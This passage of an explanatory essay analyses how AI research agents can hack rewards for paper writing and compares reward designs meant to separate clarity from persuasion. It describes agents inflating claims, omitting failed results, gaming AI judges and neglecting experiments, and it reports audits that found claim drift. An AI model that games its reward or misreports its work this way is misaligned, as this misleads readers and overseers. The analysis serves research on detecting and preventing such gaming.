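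One objection is that no person checks the rewrite. Conferences hold authors responsible for everything in their papers, including text written by AI, so an author could commit plagiarism or misconduct without knowing it. That is a good reason to check a rewrite before submitting it, but it doesn't show that the rewrite is misleading, because the same words inform readers equally well whether or not the author has checked them.

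Baumann and colleagues also point out that the rewriter adds no experiments and that its only goal is a higher score from an AI reviewer. A higher score is therefore poor evidence of better research. The rewriter may still make a paper clearer, so whether readers benefit depends on what it changed.

Their last reply is that rewriting makes papers more alike even if it makes them clearer. The average similarity between the abstracts and introductions of different papers rose from 0.497 to 0.529 after rewriting, out of a maximum of 1. If every author tried to please the same few models, unconventional ways of presenting research might disappear. That would be a loss to the field, although each paper could still give readers an accurate view of its results.

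The disagreement is partly about what a reviewing system should reward. Baumann and colleagues require that it resist changes that raise scores "without genuine improvement of scientific content". Version C has the same content as version U, so on a strict reading, a higher score for C would count as gaming. Yet most people would want a reviewer to prefer C, and Baumann and colleagues also count readability as an improvement.

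Their stronger evidence is that most of the rewriters' more substantial edits were inventions, such as interpretations that the experiments did not support. Those edits make readers' beliefs less accurate, so they would count as reward hacking even if the target were readers' understanding.

Li and colleagues describe the effect of rhetoric on AI reviewers as a potential form of reward hacking, though they concede that "clarity and exposition legitimately matter" in reviews. Their concern is whether wording changes judgments of scientific merit. A clearer paper could deserve a better presentation score, but it would be suspicious if its soundness score also rose, as sometimes happened in their experiment.

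This is a useful warning sign but not proof of a problem, because plainer wording may reveal a control experiment the reviewer had missed. In their ethics statement, Li and colleagues also caution against treating higher scores as improvements in scientific merit.

### How an agent divides its effort

In the cases so far, the writing changed but the experiments stayed the same. A reward can also affect how much work an agent puts into experiments and how much into writing. Kleinberg and Raghavan model an agent with a fixed amount of effort and an evaluator who cannot see how the agent divides it. The evaluator sees only measurements that the effort affects, such as a test score, and chooses how to reward the agent based on them.

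Suppose a research agent has one unit of effort to divide among experiments (e), clarity (c) and hype (h), and that its citation score is

score = 1e + 2c + 3h, where e + c + h = 1

Putting all the effort into hype gives a score of 3, and moving half of it to experiments would lower the score to 2. The numbers are invented, but it is realistic that changing the wording costs less than changing the experiments. Baumann and colleagues' automatic rewrites cost about $0.25 per paper, while the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study each had $3,000 of model usage for a research project.

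Doubling the reward per point would not help, because hype would still earn three times as much as experiments for the same effort. A third of a unit of effort on hype raises the score as much as a whole unit on experiments, leaving two-thirds of a unit to use elsewhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if an agent can replace an action with others that take less effort, without lowering any measurement, it will put no effort into that action under any rule that always gives more reward for better measurements.

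The designers therefore have to change what they measure or which measurements they reward:

| Reward | Return on experiments | Return on clarity | Return on hype | Where the effort goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation score alone | 1 | 2 | 3 | Hype |
| Hype earns nothing | 1 | 2 | 0 | Clarity |
| Hype earns nothing, and experiments that hold up earn 2 more | 3 | 2 | 0 | Experiments |

A penalty of more than 1 point per unit of hype would make clarity the best choice. Clarity would still earn more than experiments, so experiments need a separate reward. In the last row, that reward could come from someone who repeats the experiments.

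Two flawed measurements sometimes work better together than either does alone. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a student can study, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. Each unit of effort spent studying adds 2 points to both the test score and the homework score. The same effort adds 3 points to the test score alone if spent cheating, or 3 to the homework score alone if spent copying. Studying is therefore the worse choice when only one score counts, but the best choice when the two are added together.

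If the grade is the average of the two scores and returns are linear, a unit of studying adds (2 + 2) / 2 = 2 points because it raises both scores, while a unit of cheating or copying raises only one and adds 3 / 2 = 1.5. A research reward could similarly combine a judge's score for the abstract with a test of whether other people can repeat the result. Hype may raise the judge's score, but good experiments can raise both.

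In these examples the agent puts all its effort into one activity because the returns are linear. Real returns usually diminish. The tenth promotional adjective, for example, probably adds less than the first. If the score were √e + 2√c + 3√h, the agent would put 7% of its effort into experiments, 29% into clarity and 64% into hype. Making hype worthless would raise the share for experiments to only 20%. If the designers also tripled the return on experiments, that share would rise to 69%, with the other 31% still going to clarity.

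### Honest edits and neglected experiments

A reward could eliminate hype and still lead to worse research. Suppose an agent has ten weeks for a project and makes only honest edits. Each week of experiments produces 10 points of knowledge, and each week of editing halves the share of readers who do not understand the paper. The value of the project is the knowledge it produces multiplied by the share of readers who understand it. With w weeks of editing,

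value = 10 × (10 − w) × (1 − 0.5ʷ)

The designers reward only the share of readers who understand the paper.

| Weeks of editing | Knowledge produced | Readers who understand | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50% | 45 |
| 3 | 70 | 88% | 61 |
| 6 | 40 | 98% | 39 |
| 9 | 10 | 99.8% | 10 |

Increasing editing from one week to three raises both the reward and the value. After that, the reward keeps rising while the value falls, until almost everyone understands the paper but it contains almost nothing. A policy of editing for nine weeks earns more reward than one of editing for three but has less value, the kind of reversal Skalse and colleagues describe. If the agent originally edited for one week, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would count six weeks as hacking but not five, because five weeks still gives a value of 48.

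The agent hacks its reward by spending too little time on experiments, not through any individual edit. Each edit makes the existing paper clearer, and someone who compared two drafts would find nothing wrong.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about agents with limited resources. If a reward covers only some of the things people value, and the agent settles on the state that maximizes it, everything the reward leaves out falls to its minimum. If any of those things were above its minimum, the agent could shift resources from it to a rewarded activity and increase its reward.

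The theorem assumes that more of one thing always means less of another. This may not describe AI agents well, because a $0.25 rewrite uses almost none of a $3,000 research budget. But if experiments earned no reward, training would still give the agent no reason to run them well.

Schools have a similar problem with high-stakes tests. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote Daniel Koretz's list of seven kinds of test preparation, which includes working harder, cheating and "reallocation", or moving lessons toward the material on the test. With reallocation, students may really learn that material while their knowledge of everything else gets worse.

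An activity can be useful without being what the designers most wanted to encourage. Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, give the example of a patient at risk of heart disease. A better diet and cholesterol-lowering medicine both reduce the risk, so neither is gaming, but a doctor may prefer the patient to change diet. Clearer writing can likewise make research more valuable even if the developers mainly wanted better experiments. To notice an agent neglecting its experiments, the developers would have to track how many datasets, controls and repeated runs it uses per project over training.

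## Reward designs that could separate clarity from persuasion

Developers can change which text a judge model receives, what evidence it checks, or when an agent earns its reward. A good reward would be highest for version C of the invented paper, which is accurate and clear, and lower for version U, which is accurate but obscure. Leaving the two failures out of version P should not increase its reward.

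### One standard form for every paper

An agent gains little from its wording if another model rewrites every paper into the same form before the judge reads it. The neutral restatements in *TIGER* are one example. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) uses a stricter form to compare research ideas from four sources. Each idea gets a title, a motivation of 259 to 330 words and a method of 449 to 866 words. Every method must include and explain equations, so that an idea can't win just by looking more technical.

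This kind of rewrite should remove words like "groundbreaking". But it would also remove the difference between versions U and C, which report the same facts, so an agent would have no reason to write clearly. Version P would still report three successes and no failures, because the rewriter can't restore results missing from its input. A judge that favors methods without known failures would rank P first.

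A form with fixed fields could make some omissions visible. *SGHA* (2026), which compares ways of finding research problems, puts each candidate problem into a form that includes a field for risks and caveats. If a method produced nothing for a field, the field contains "not provided". A similar form for experimental papers could include a field for the number of datasets the agent tested. The agent that wrote version P would then have to leave the field blank, disclose all five, or falsely write "three". A false statement is easier to check against the logs than a missing one.

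Standard forms can also remove honest information. One of the idea generators in *ResearchStudio-Idea* adds notes about design choices it has not settled. *ResearchStudio-Idea* deletes these notes before judging because no other source includes them and leaving them in would impose an "honesty tax". This makes the comparison fairer if judges mark ideas down for admitting doubts. But an agent trained on the resulting scores would get no reward for writing the notes, and the judge would not see any important doubts they contained.

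Uniform wording does not make a judge good at recognizing substance, either. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), researchers rewrote 72 student mathematics solutions that an AI judge had badly misgraded, putting them in a standard format. The judge still badly misgraded 88.9% of them. Even the small improvement could be chance, since the researchers had picked cases the judge had already gotten wrong. In *Style over Substance?*, the AI reviewer that agreed best with human reviewers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had only about a 71% chance of scoring a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one.

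### Judges trained to ignore style

Developers can instead leave the papers unchanged and train the judge to ignore style. A causal reward model is meant to respond only to features that make an answer better, such as factual accuracy, and not to features that tend to accompany good answers, such as length.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train such a model, called Crome, on two kinds of artificial example. For the first kind, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question and then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. Crome learns to prefer the better version. For the second kind, the researchers attach two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so Crome learns to score them equally, however long or well formatted they are. The penalty for an unequal score is

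penalty = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)], where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

and d is the difference between the two scores. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

With one base model, Crome picked the better answer 87.8% of the time on RewardBench, a test covering chat, safety and reasoning, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary reward model. But when researchers paraphrased the texts or otherwise altered them without changing their meaning, Crome's accuracy still fell by about a fifth, only slightly less than an earlier method's.

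This design can still reward clarity. Srivastava and colleagues' illustration treats clarity as a real quality and length as a distraction that comes with it. Developers of a research judge could also list clarity as a real quality, but they would need examples in which one version is clearer and not just more persuasive. They would already need a way to tell clarity from persuasiveness to make those examples.

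Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose CausalRM, a reward model that splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one of them. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the representation is adjusted until it can't. That other part is meant to hold irrelevant features such as length.

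To test this, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the training data, mostly in front of the answers people had preferred. In the test data, they added it to good and bad answers alike. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points on the main dialogue test, compared with 1.7 for CausalRM. CausalRM's scores for mathematics answers also barely changed with the length of the answer.

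These results are encouraging because the planted phrase did predict the preferred answer during training. But the method doesn't identify which predictive features are causes. If promotional words predict citations in the training data, the second predictor could use them too, so training might move them into the part that determines the reward. Yang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and dialogue, where a good answer is easier to define than a good research paper.

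### A style-aware judge of research ideas

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, tested judges on research ideas rather than full papers. They had an AI model write 15 variants of each of 600 ideas from conference papers. Some variants changed only the style, for example by sounding more confident or stressing novelty. Others added substance, removed it or introduced a logical flaw, and a few combined a weak idea with grand language.

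The researchers then trained a small model to detect the style of a text. It gives the judge a note on the kind of style, how far the text is from neutral, and an instruction not to reward the difference. The table shows averages for four general-purpose judges:

| Measure | Judge alone | Judge told to consider style | Judge with style detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score when only style changes | 0.566 | 0.581 | 0.501 |
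| Scores the stronger version of an idea higher | 50.4% | 55.1% | 75.9% |
| Scores a plain, strong idea above a weak one with persuasive packaging | 55.4% | 57.1% | 89.9% |

The detector helped judges recognize substance much more than it reduced their sensitivity to style. Simply telling a judge to consider style had little effect. The detector was trained on variants like those in the test, so it may do worse on other kinds of packaging.

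Developers should not aim only for low sensitivity to style, because a judge that gives every paper a 6 is completely insensitive to style but useless as a reward. In one setting, a specialized reviewing model's scores changed by only 0.078 when the style changed, but it never scored a stronger idea above a weaker one. Ji and colleagues call this score collapse.

Some sensitivity to style may be justified. Ji and colleagues average the change over five scores, including one for clarity, which changed the most. A wordy version of an idea may be less clear, and a judge that scored it lower for that reason would look biased on their measure. Human annotators also found that only 92.5% of the style rewrites they checked kept the original substance.

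### Biases that remain in reward models

Several biases are still common in strong reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on questions with known answers. Adding an expression of doubt to the correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A research agent trained with such a reward model could learn to drop honest doubts, even if the model ignored obvious hype.

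Attempts to fix one bias can create another. Developers had trained some of the newer models not to favor long answers, and those models tended to penalize long correct answers, sometimes preferring shorter wrong ones. All five models also tended to agree with users, siding with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could answer correctly by themselves.

Fein and colleagues' remedy works on the judge's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while reading. For hedging, they average the activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, and take the difference as a direction p (scaled to length 1). They then remove that direction from the activations h for any new text:

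h′ = h − (p · h) p

This greatly reduced the penalty for hedging. It also reduced biases about length and answer position, and hardly affected accuracy on a broad test. It did not fix the tendency to agree with users, and the researchers expect that such a simple method also won't remove the judges' preferences for particular language models' writing styles. An agent could learn one of those styles without using any promotional words.

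Even a judge without any of these biases would find nothing to correct in version P once the agent deleted the word "consistently", because the remaining sentence is plain and true. The judge needs evidence beyond the sentence itself to notice the problem.

### Claims checked against the rest of the paper

The easiest evidence to obtain for checking a claim is in the paper's own methods and results. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that takes a claim from an abstract or introduction, finds the relevant passages, tables and figures in the rest of the paper, and scores how far the claim goes beyond them. A score of 0 means the evidence fully supports the claim, and 1 means the claim is clearly overstated.

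The researchers collected 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers. Eight AI models scored the claims, sometimes with access to the original peer reviews, and the researchers trained smaller models to predict these scores. The best smaller model's agreement with the average score rose from 0.32 before training to 0.58 after, where 1 would be perfect. In a smaller check, two human evaluators each rated 30 claims, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.62.

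In one example, James and colleagues rewrote a claim from a published paper about how a model represents sentences, without changing the evidence. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments and no proof. A version that began "Our observations suggest" and described one of several influences scored 0.1. An overclaiming check should detect this kind of difference.

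Used as a reward, however, the score could teach an agent to say as little as possible. "Accuracy may have changed on some datasets" is not overstated, but it is much less useful than version C. Li (2026) proposes in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that a paper should make the strongest claim its evidence supports and also name a stronger claim that the evidence does not support. The paper does not test this idea experimentally. The agent in the invented example could write that the method helped on three of five datasets, and that this does not show it would help on most others. A reward based on this idea would penalize claims that are too weak as well as those that are too strong.

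Checking a paper only against itself creates another bad incentive. Suppose the agent writes "The method improves accuracy on every dataset we tried" above a table of five results, two of them failures. The check would catch the contradiction, but the agent could resolve it either by correcting the sentence or by deleting the failures from the table. A reward for agreement between a paper's claims and its contents could therefore turn overclaiming into selective framing. James and colleagues propose using a high score only to prompt a person to look more closely, not as a reason to reject the paper.

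### Claims checked against the experimental record

A developer who has an agent's logs can check claims against what the agent did. The XCIENTIST system, built by Wang and colleagues, supports this by linking each idea to the sources behind it, the described method to the code, and each conclusion to the experiments. Before an experiment, the system writes a contract that lists the baseline, the planned changes and the required outputs. Separate validators check the results, and failed checks stay in the record.

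These links matter because an agent's method can change during a project. In one traffic-forecasting project, the task was to add corrections to an existing model, but XCIENTIST's first candidate replaced the model entirely. A paper that attributed that candidate's score to an added correction would have described an experiment that never took place. Later versions restored the original model.

Wang and colleagues audited claims from XCIENTIST and three other research systems on three projects. XCIENTIST's rates of 3.6% to 16.7% combine mismatches, or "claim drift", with unverifiable claims. The researchers later used GPT-6 Astra to search more widely for evidence on the unverifiable claims. The totals below count a claim once for each kind of link it needed:

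| Result | XCIENTIST (362 records) | Other systems (344 records) |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch in the first audit | 3 | 14 |
| Unverifiable in the first audit | 26 | 172 |
| Mismatch found by the wider search | 1 | 34 |
| Still unverifiable after the wider search | 3 | 25 |

Adding the two searches gives mismatch rates of about 1% for XCIENTIST and 14% for the others. Most of the original difference came from XCIENTIST's better records, but it also seems to have made fewer false claims. These numbers are not a controlled comparison, because XCIENTIST's developers ran the audit themselves and the systems made different claims about their work. People who rechecked 20 records changed six labels, mostly because they found missing evidence. The study used the audit only to measure the systems, not to train them.

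AI judges may disagree about what counts as overclaiming even when they can see a record of the work. In *K-Bench* (2026), three AI judges received agents' claims and evidence of their actions in 1,602 runs of scientific tasks. At least one judge reported overclaiming in 54.4% of the runs, but all three did in only 12.9%. A reward based on one judge would therefore punish many papers that the other two considered acceptable.

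The record can also include earlier research. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes a judge that looks up earlier papers before deciding whether an idea is new. The judge compared 26 real follow-up ideas with AI-written ones, preferring the researchers' version in 13 pairs and the AI version in 9. Four of its verdicts differed from those of a judge that read only the text, all in favor of the AI version. Four changes are too few to show a trend, but the design at least lets a judge check claims of novelty.

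Access to the record is necessary for catching version P's omission, but checking each claim is not enough. Without "consistently", version P claims only that the method improved accuracy on three datasets. The logs confirm this, so a claim-by-claim audit would pass it. The auditor also has to go in the other direction, starting from the results in the logs and asking whether the paper reports them:

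support = supported claims ÷ all claims in the paper

coverage = reported results ÷ all relevant results in the record

All three versions score 100% on support. Versions U and C also score 100% on coverage, but version P scores 60% because it reports three of the five results.

Coverage is hard to measure in a real project. An agent may run thousands of small tests while fixing bugs, too many to report. If the agent decides which ones are relevant, it can label its failures as debugging, so someone else should decide which results belong in the paper. The agent could also run tests outside the official log, so the software that runs the experiments should keep the log.

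### Questions written from the record

A coverage check would give versions U and C the same reward. To reward clarity, a developer could ask readers questions about the experiments and reward the agent when the readers answer correctly. The questions would have to come from the record, because version P gives no sign of the two failures.

Suppose readers have one minute with each version. They answer how many datasets the agent tested and how many the method helped on. A longer test adds a third question, how many the method did not help on. All readers of version C get everything right. Only 40% of those who read version U work out the answers in time, and the rest leave them blank. Readers of version P answer "three", "three" and "none".

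| Version | Two questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|
| U | 40% | 40% |
| C | 100% | 100% |
| P | 50% | 33% |

Version C comes first in both tests because it gives the full result in a form everyone understands. Whether U or P comes second depends on how many questions concern the missing failures. Developers should also subtract the score of people who answer without reading the paper, so that an agent doesn't earn a reward for facts its readers already knew.

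The science-news model in *KnowledgeGain* and the question-based measure tested by Guo and colleagues offer some support for this approach, but both projects worked from published abstracts. Using questions from an agent's full record to train it to write papers goes further and needs its own test.

Human readers would be too slow and expensive for most training runs, but a strong AI reader might understand version U as easily as version C, which would remove the reward for clarity. Developers could use weaker models or limit the reading time, but they would have to check regularly that whatever helps these models also helps people.

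An agent could also tailor its writing to the test questions. If every test asked for the number of datasets, the agent would state that number prominently and neglect topics the tests never covered, such as how it chose its settings. Drawing questions at random from a large, hidden set would make this harder. If another model wrote the questions from the agent's logs, the agent might still influence them, for example by describing successes in detail and recording failures only as numbers.

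It is harder to prevent an agent from choosing easier experiments. An agent that tests its method on one dataset can write, "The method improved accuracy on the one dataset we tried." Readers will fully understand this, and the paper omits nothing. A reward for comprehension alone would therefore favor small, simple projects over difficult ones with complicated results.

### Plans judged before the results

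Some journals offer human authors a format called a registered report, in which reviewers judge the question and methods before the authors collect their data. If the reviewers approve the plan, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan.

A research agent could earn most of its reward in the same way. In the invented example, it would submit a plan to test its method on five named datasets, and a judge would score the importance of the question and the quality of the test. Versions U, C and P would all earn the same reward because they come from the same plan. This reward would give the agent no reason to hide the two failures, but also no reason to write clearly.

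The plan also makes coverage much easier to check, because it lists the five datasets and anyone can see that version P leaves out two. In the model by Dai and colleagues, uncertainty about the number of experiments hurts the expert, and the plan removes much of that uncertainty.

An agent could still test its method in secret and write the plan afterward. Suppose a method does nothing, but chance makes it look helpful on half of all datasets. The agent tries it on ten datasets, sees it appear to work on about five, and registers only those. If the agent can reuse the earlier results, it will report success on every registered dataset, but if it has to repeat the experiments with fresh data, about half should fail. The design therefore requires time-stamped logs and fresh data.

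A judge that scores plans is also open to persuasion. A plan is mostly text, and Ji and colleagues measured style effects on ideas without results. Reviewing the plan separately removes the agent's incentive to distort the results, but not its incentive to oversell the question.

Judging only the plan also gives no credit for unexpected discoveries. An agent might notice something important in a failed experiment and have no reason to pursue it. Developers could allow extra experiments if the paper labels them as unplanned, and reward them less until someone has repeated them.

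Using hypothesis registration in a reward is, for now, mainly a proposal for training agents. GPT-5.6 Sol registered its hypotheses in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but the registration was not part of a reward.

### Replication and substantive reuse

The rewards described so far depend on a judge or a test. Developers could instead wait and reward a result if other people can repeat it or build on it. A citation would earn a reward if the citing paper used the method, extended the theory or tested the finding again, but not if it only mentioned the work in a list. The "influential" citations in the study by Zhao and colleagues are a step in this direction.

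A reward based on the number of successful uses would still favor version P. Suppose the method works for 57% of the labs that try it, and that ten labs try it after reading version P, five after reading version C and none after reading version U. Version P then leads to an average of 5.7 successful uses and version C to 2.9.

Subtracting a penalty for each failure doesn't fix this. If the penalty is less than about 1.3 times the reward for a success, each trial raises the total reward on average, so version P still comes first. If the penalty is larger, each trial lowers the total on average, so version U comes first because nobody tries the method. Version C never comes first under this scheme. It might in reality, because clear writing helps the labs that would benefit most recognize that the method suits them, but the reward would have to measure the benefit to each lab instead of just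 counting results.

Another option is to reward accurate predictions. The paper would state the chance that the method will work on a new dataset, and the agent would pay a penalty after each independent test:

penalty = (stated chance − outcome)²

The penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the true chance of success is 57%, an agent that states 57% receives an average penalty of 0.25. An agent that states 80%, which is what readers of version P would estimate, receives an average penalty of 0.30. Exaggeration therefore increases the penalty even when it attracts more users.

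The main problem is that independent tests are rare and slow. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) proposes a way to score researchers that leaves an assessment unresolved until enough independent readers have accessed the paper being assessed. In its analyses, disputes over weak papers were seldom resolved because few independent people read those papers, and none of the remedies it tested was satisfactory. Similarly, if a reward depends on replication, many bad papers could escape a penalty because nobody tested them.

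The design also counts recognition only if it exceeds what a paper's exposure would predict. A similar correction could stop an agent from earning rewards through attention alone. But groups of agents might cite and reuse one another's work, and an agent might choose trivial results that are easy to repeat.

In fields where experiments run entirely on computers, a second AI agent could speed up replication by rerunning the method on a new dataset within hours or days. In most other fields, developers would need a model that predicts from the paper whether its results will replicate. The agent that wrote the paper could try to persuade that model, just as it could persuade a judge predicting citations.

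### Combining the scores

None of these measures covers everything, so a developer might use separate scores for substance, clarity and overstatement. Adding the scores together is risky because an agent can make up for a bad score on one with a good score on another.

Suppose a judge that reads only the paper gives version U 4 points, version C 6 and version P 9. The developers see in the logs that version P leaves out two results, so they subtract a point for each. Version P still wins with 7 points. A larger penalty would solve this case, but it would also make the judges' mistakes affect scores more. If judges disagree as often as they did in *K-Bench*, an agent might learn to avoid strong claims even when its evidence supports them.

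It may be better to treat honesty as a condition. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* uses a screen of the form min(1, p/τ) for integrity, where p is a contributor's standing and τ is a threshold. A contributor above the threshold gets the full value of 1 and can't earn extra credit for being even further above it. A research reward could multiply the judge's score by a similar screen:

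reward = judge's score × min(1, coverage ÷ required coverage)

If the developers multiply a paper's score by the share of relevant results it reports, version P's 60% coverage lowers its score from 9 points to 5.4. Version C reports every relevant result, so it keeps its 6 points and scores higher. A stricter rule would give no points to a paper with a deliberate omission, so that polish could not make up for it.

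A screen based on relative standing can fail if too many people cheat, so the reputation design also uses absolute limits. Group relative policy optimization, the training method described at the start, has a similar weakness. If an agent writes eight papers about the same experiments and all eight hide the failures, they all get the same penalty, and the comparison within the group does not discourage hiding them. Developers could add a complete and honest paper to each group for comparison.

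Checking the full record of every project would take a lot of work, but random checks might be enough. If hiding a failure gains an agent 3 points and developers check one paper in ten, the penalty for getting caught must be more than 30 points for hiding to lose points on average. This assumes the check always finds the omission.

A workable order might be to approve the plan, check the finished paper against the record, and only then reward the agent for how well readers understand it. That would rank version C first without rewarding omissions. It would still need a separate reward for difficult and important experiments, since in the effort model an agent puts its effort where the return is highest. This combination is a proposal, though none of its parts is unusual.

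| Design | Likely order of the versions | Main weakness | Use on research writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | P first, U and C tied | Removes the reward for clarity and keeps omissions | Used to compare research ideas |
| Judge that ignores style | P first, U and C nearly tied | May stop noticing quality as well | Tested on research ideas; Crome and CausalRM tested on other text |
| Claims checked against the paper | All similar | Can reward deleting contrary results | Tested for detecting overstatement |
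| Claims and coverage checked against the record | U and C tied, P last | Needs complete logs and ignores clarity | Claim audits tested; coverage reward is a proposal |
| Questions from the record | C first; U and P depend on the questions | Favors simple experiments | Related reward tested on science news; this version is a proposal |
| Plan judged before results | All tied | Agent can oversell the plan or test in secret | Used by journals; proposal for training agents |
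| Count of successful reuse | P first, then C, then U | Slow, and rewards attention | Proposal |
| Record check, then comprehension | C first, then U, with P excluded | Expensive, and depends on every check working | Proposal |
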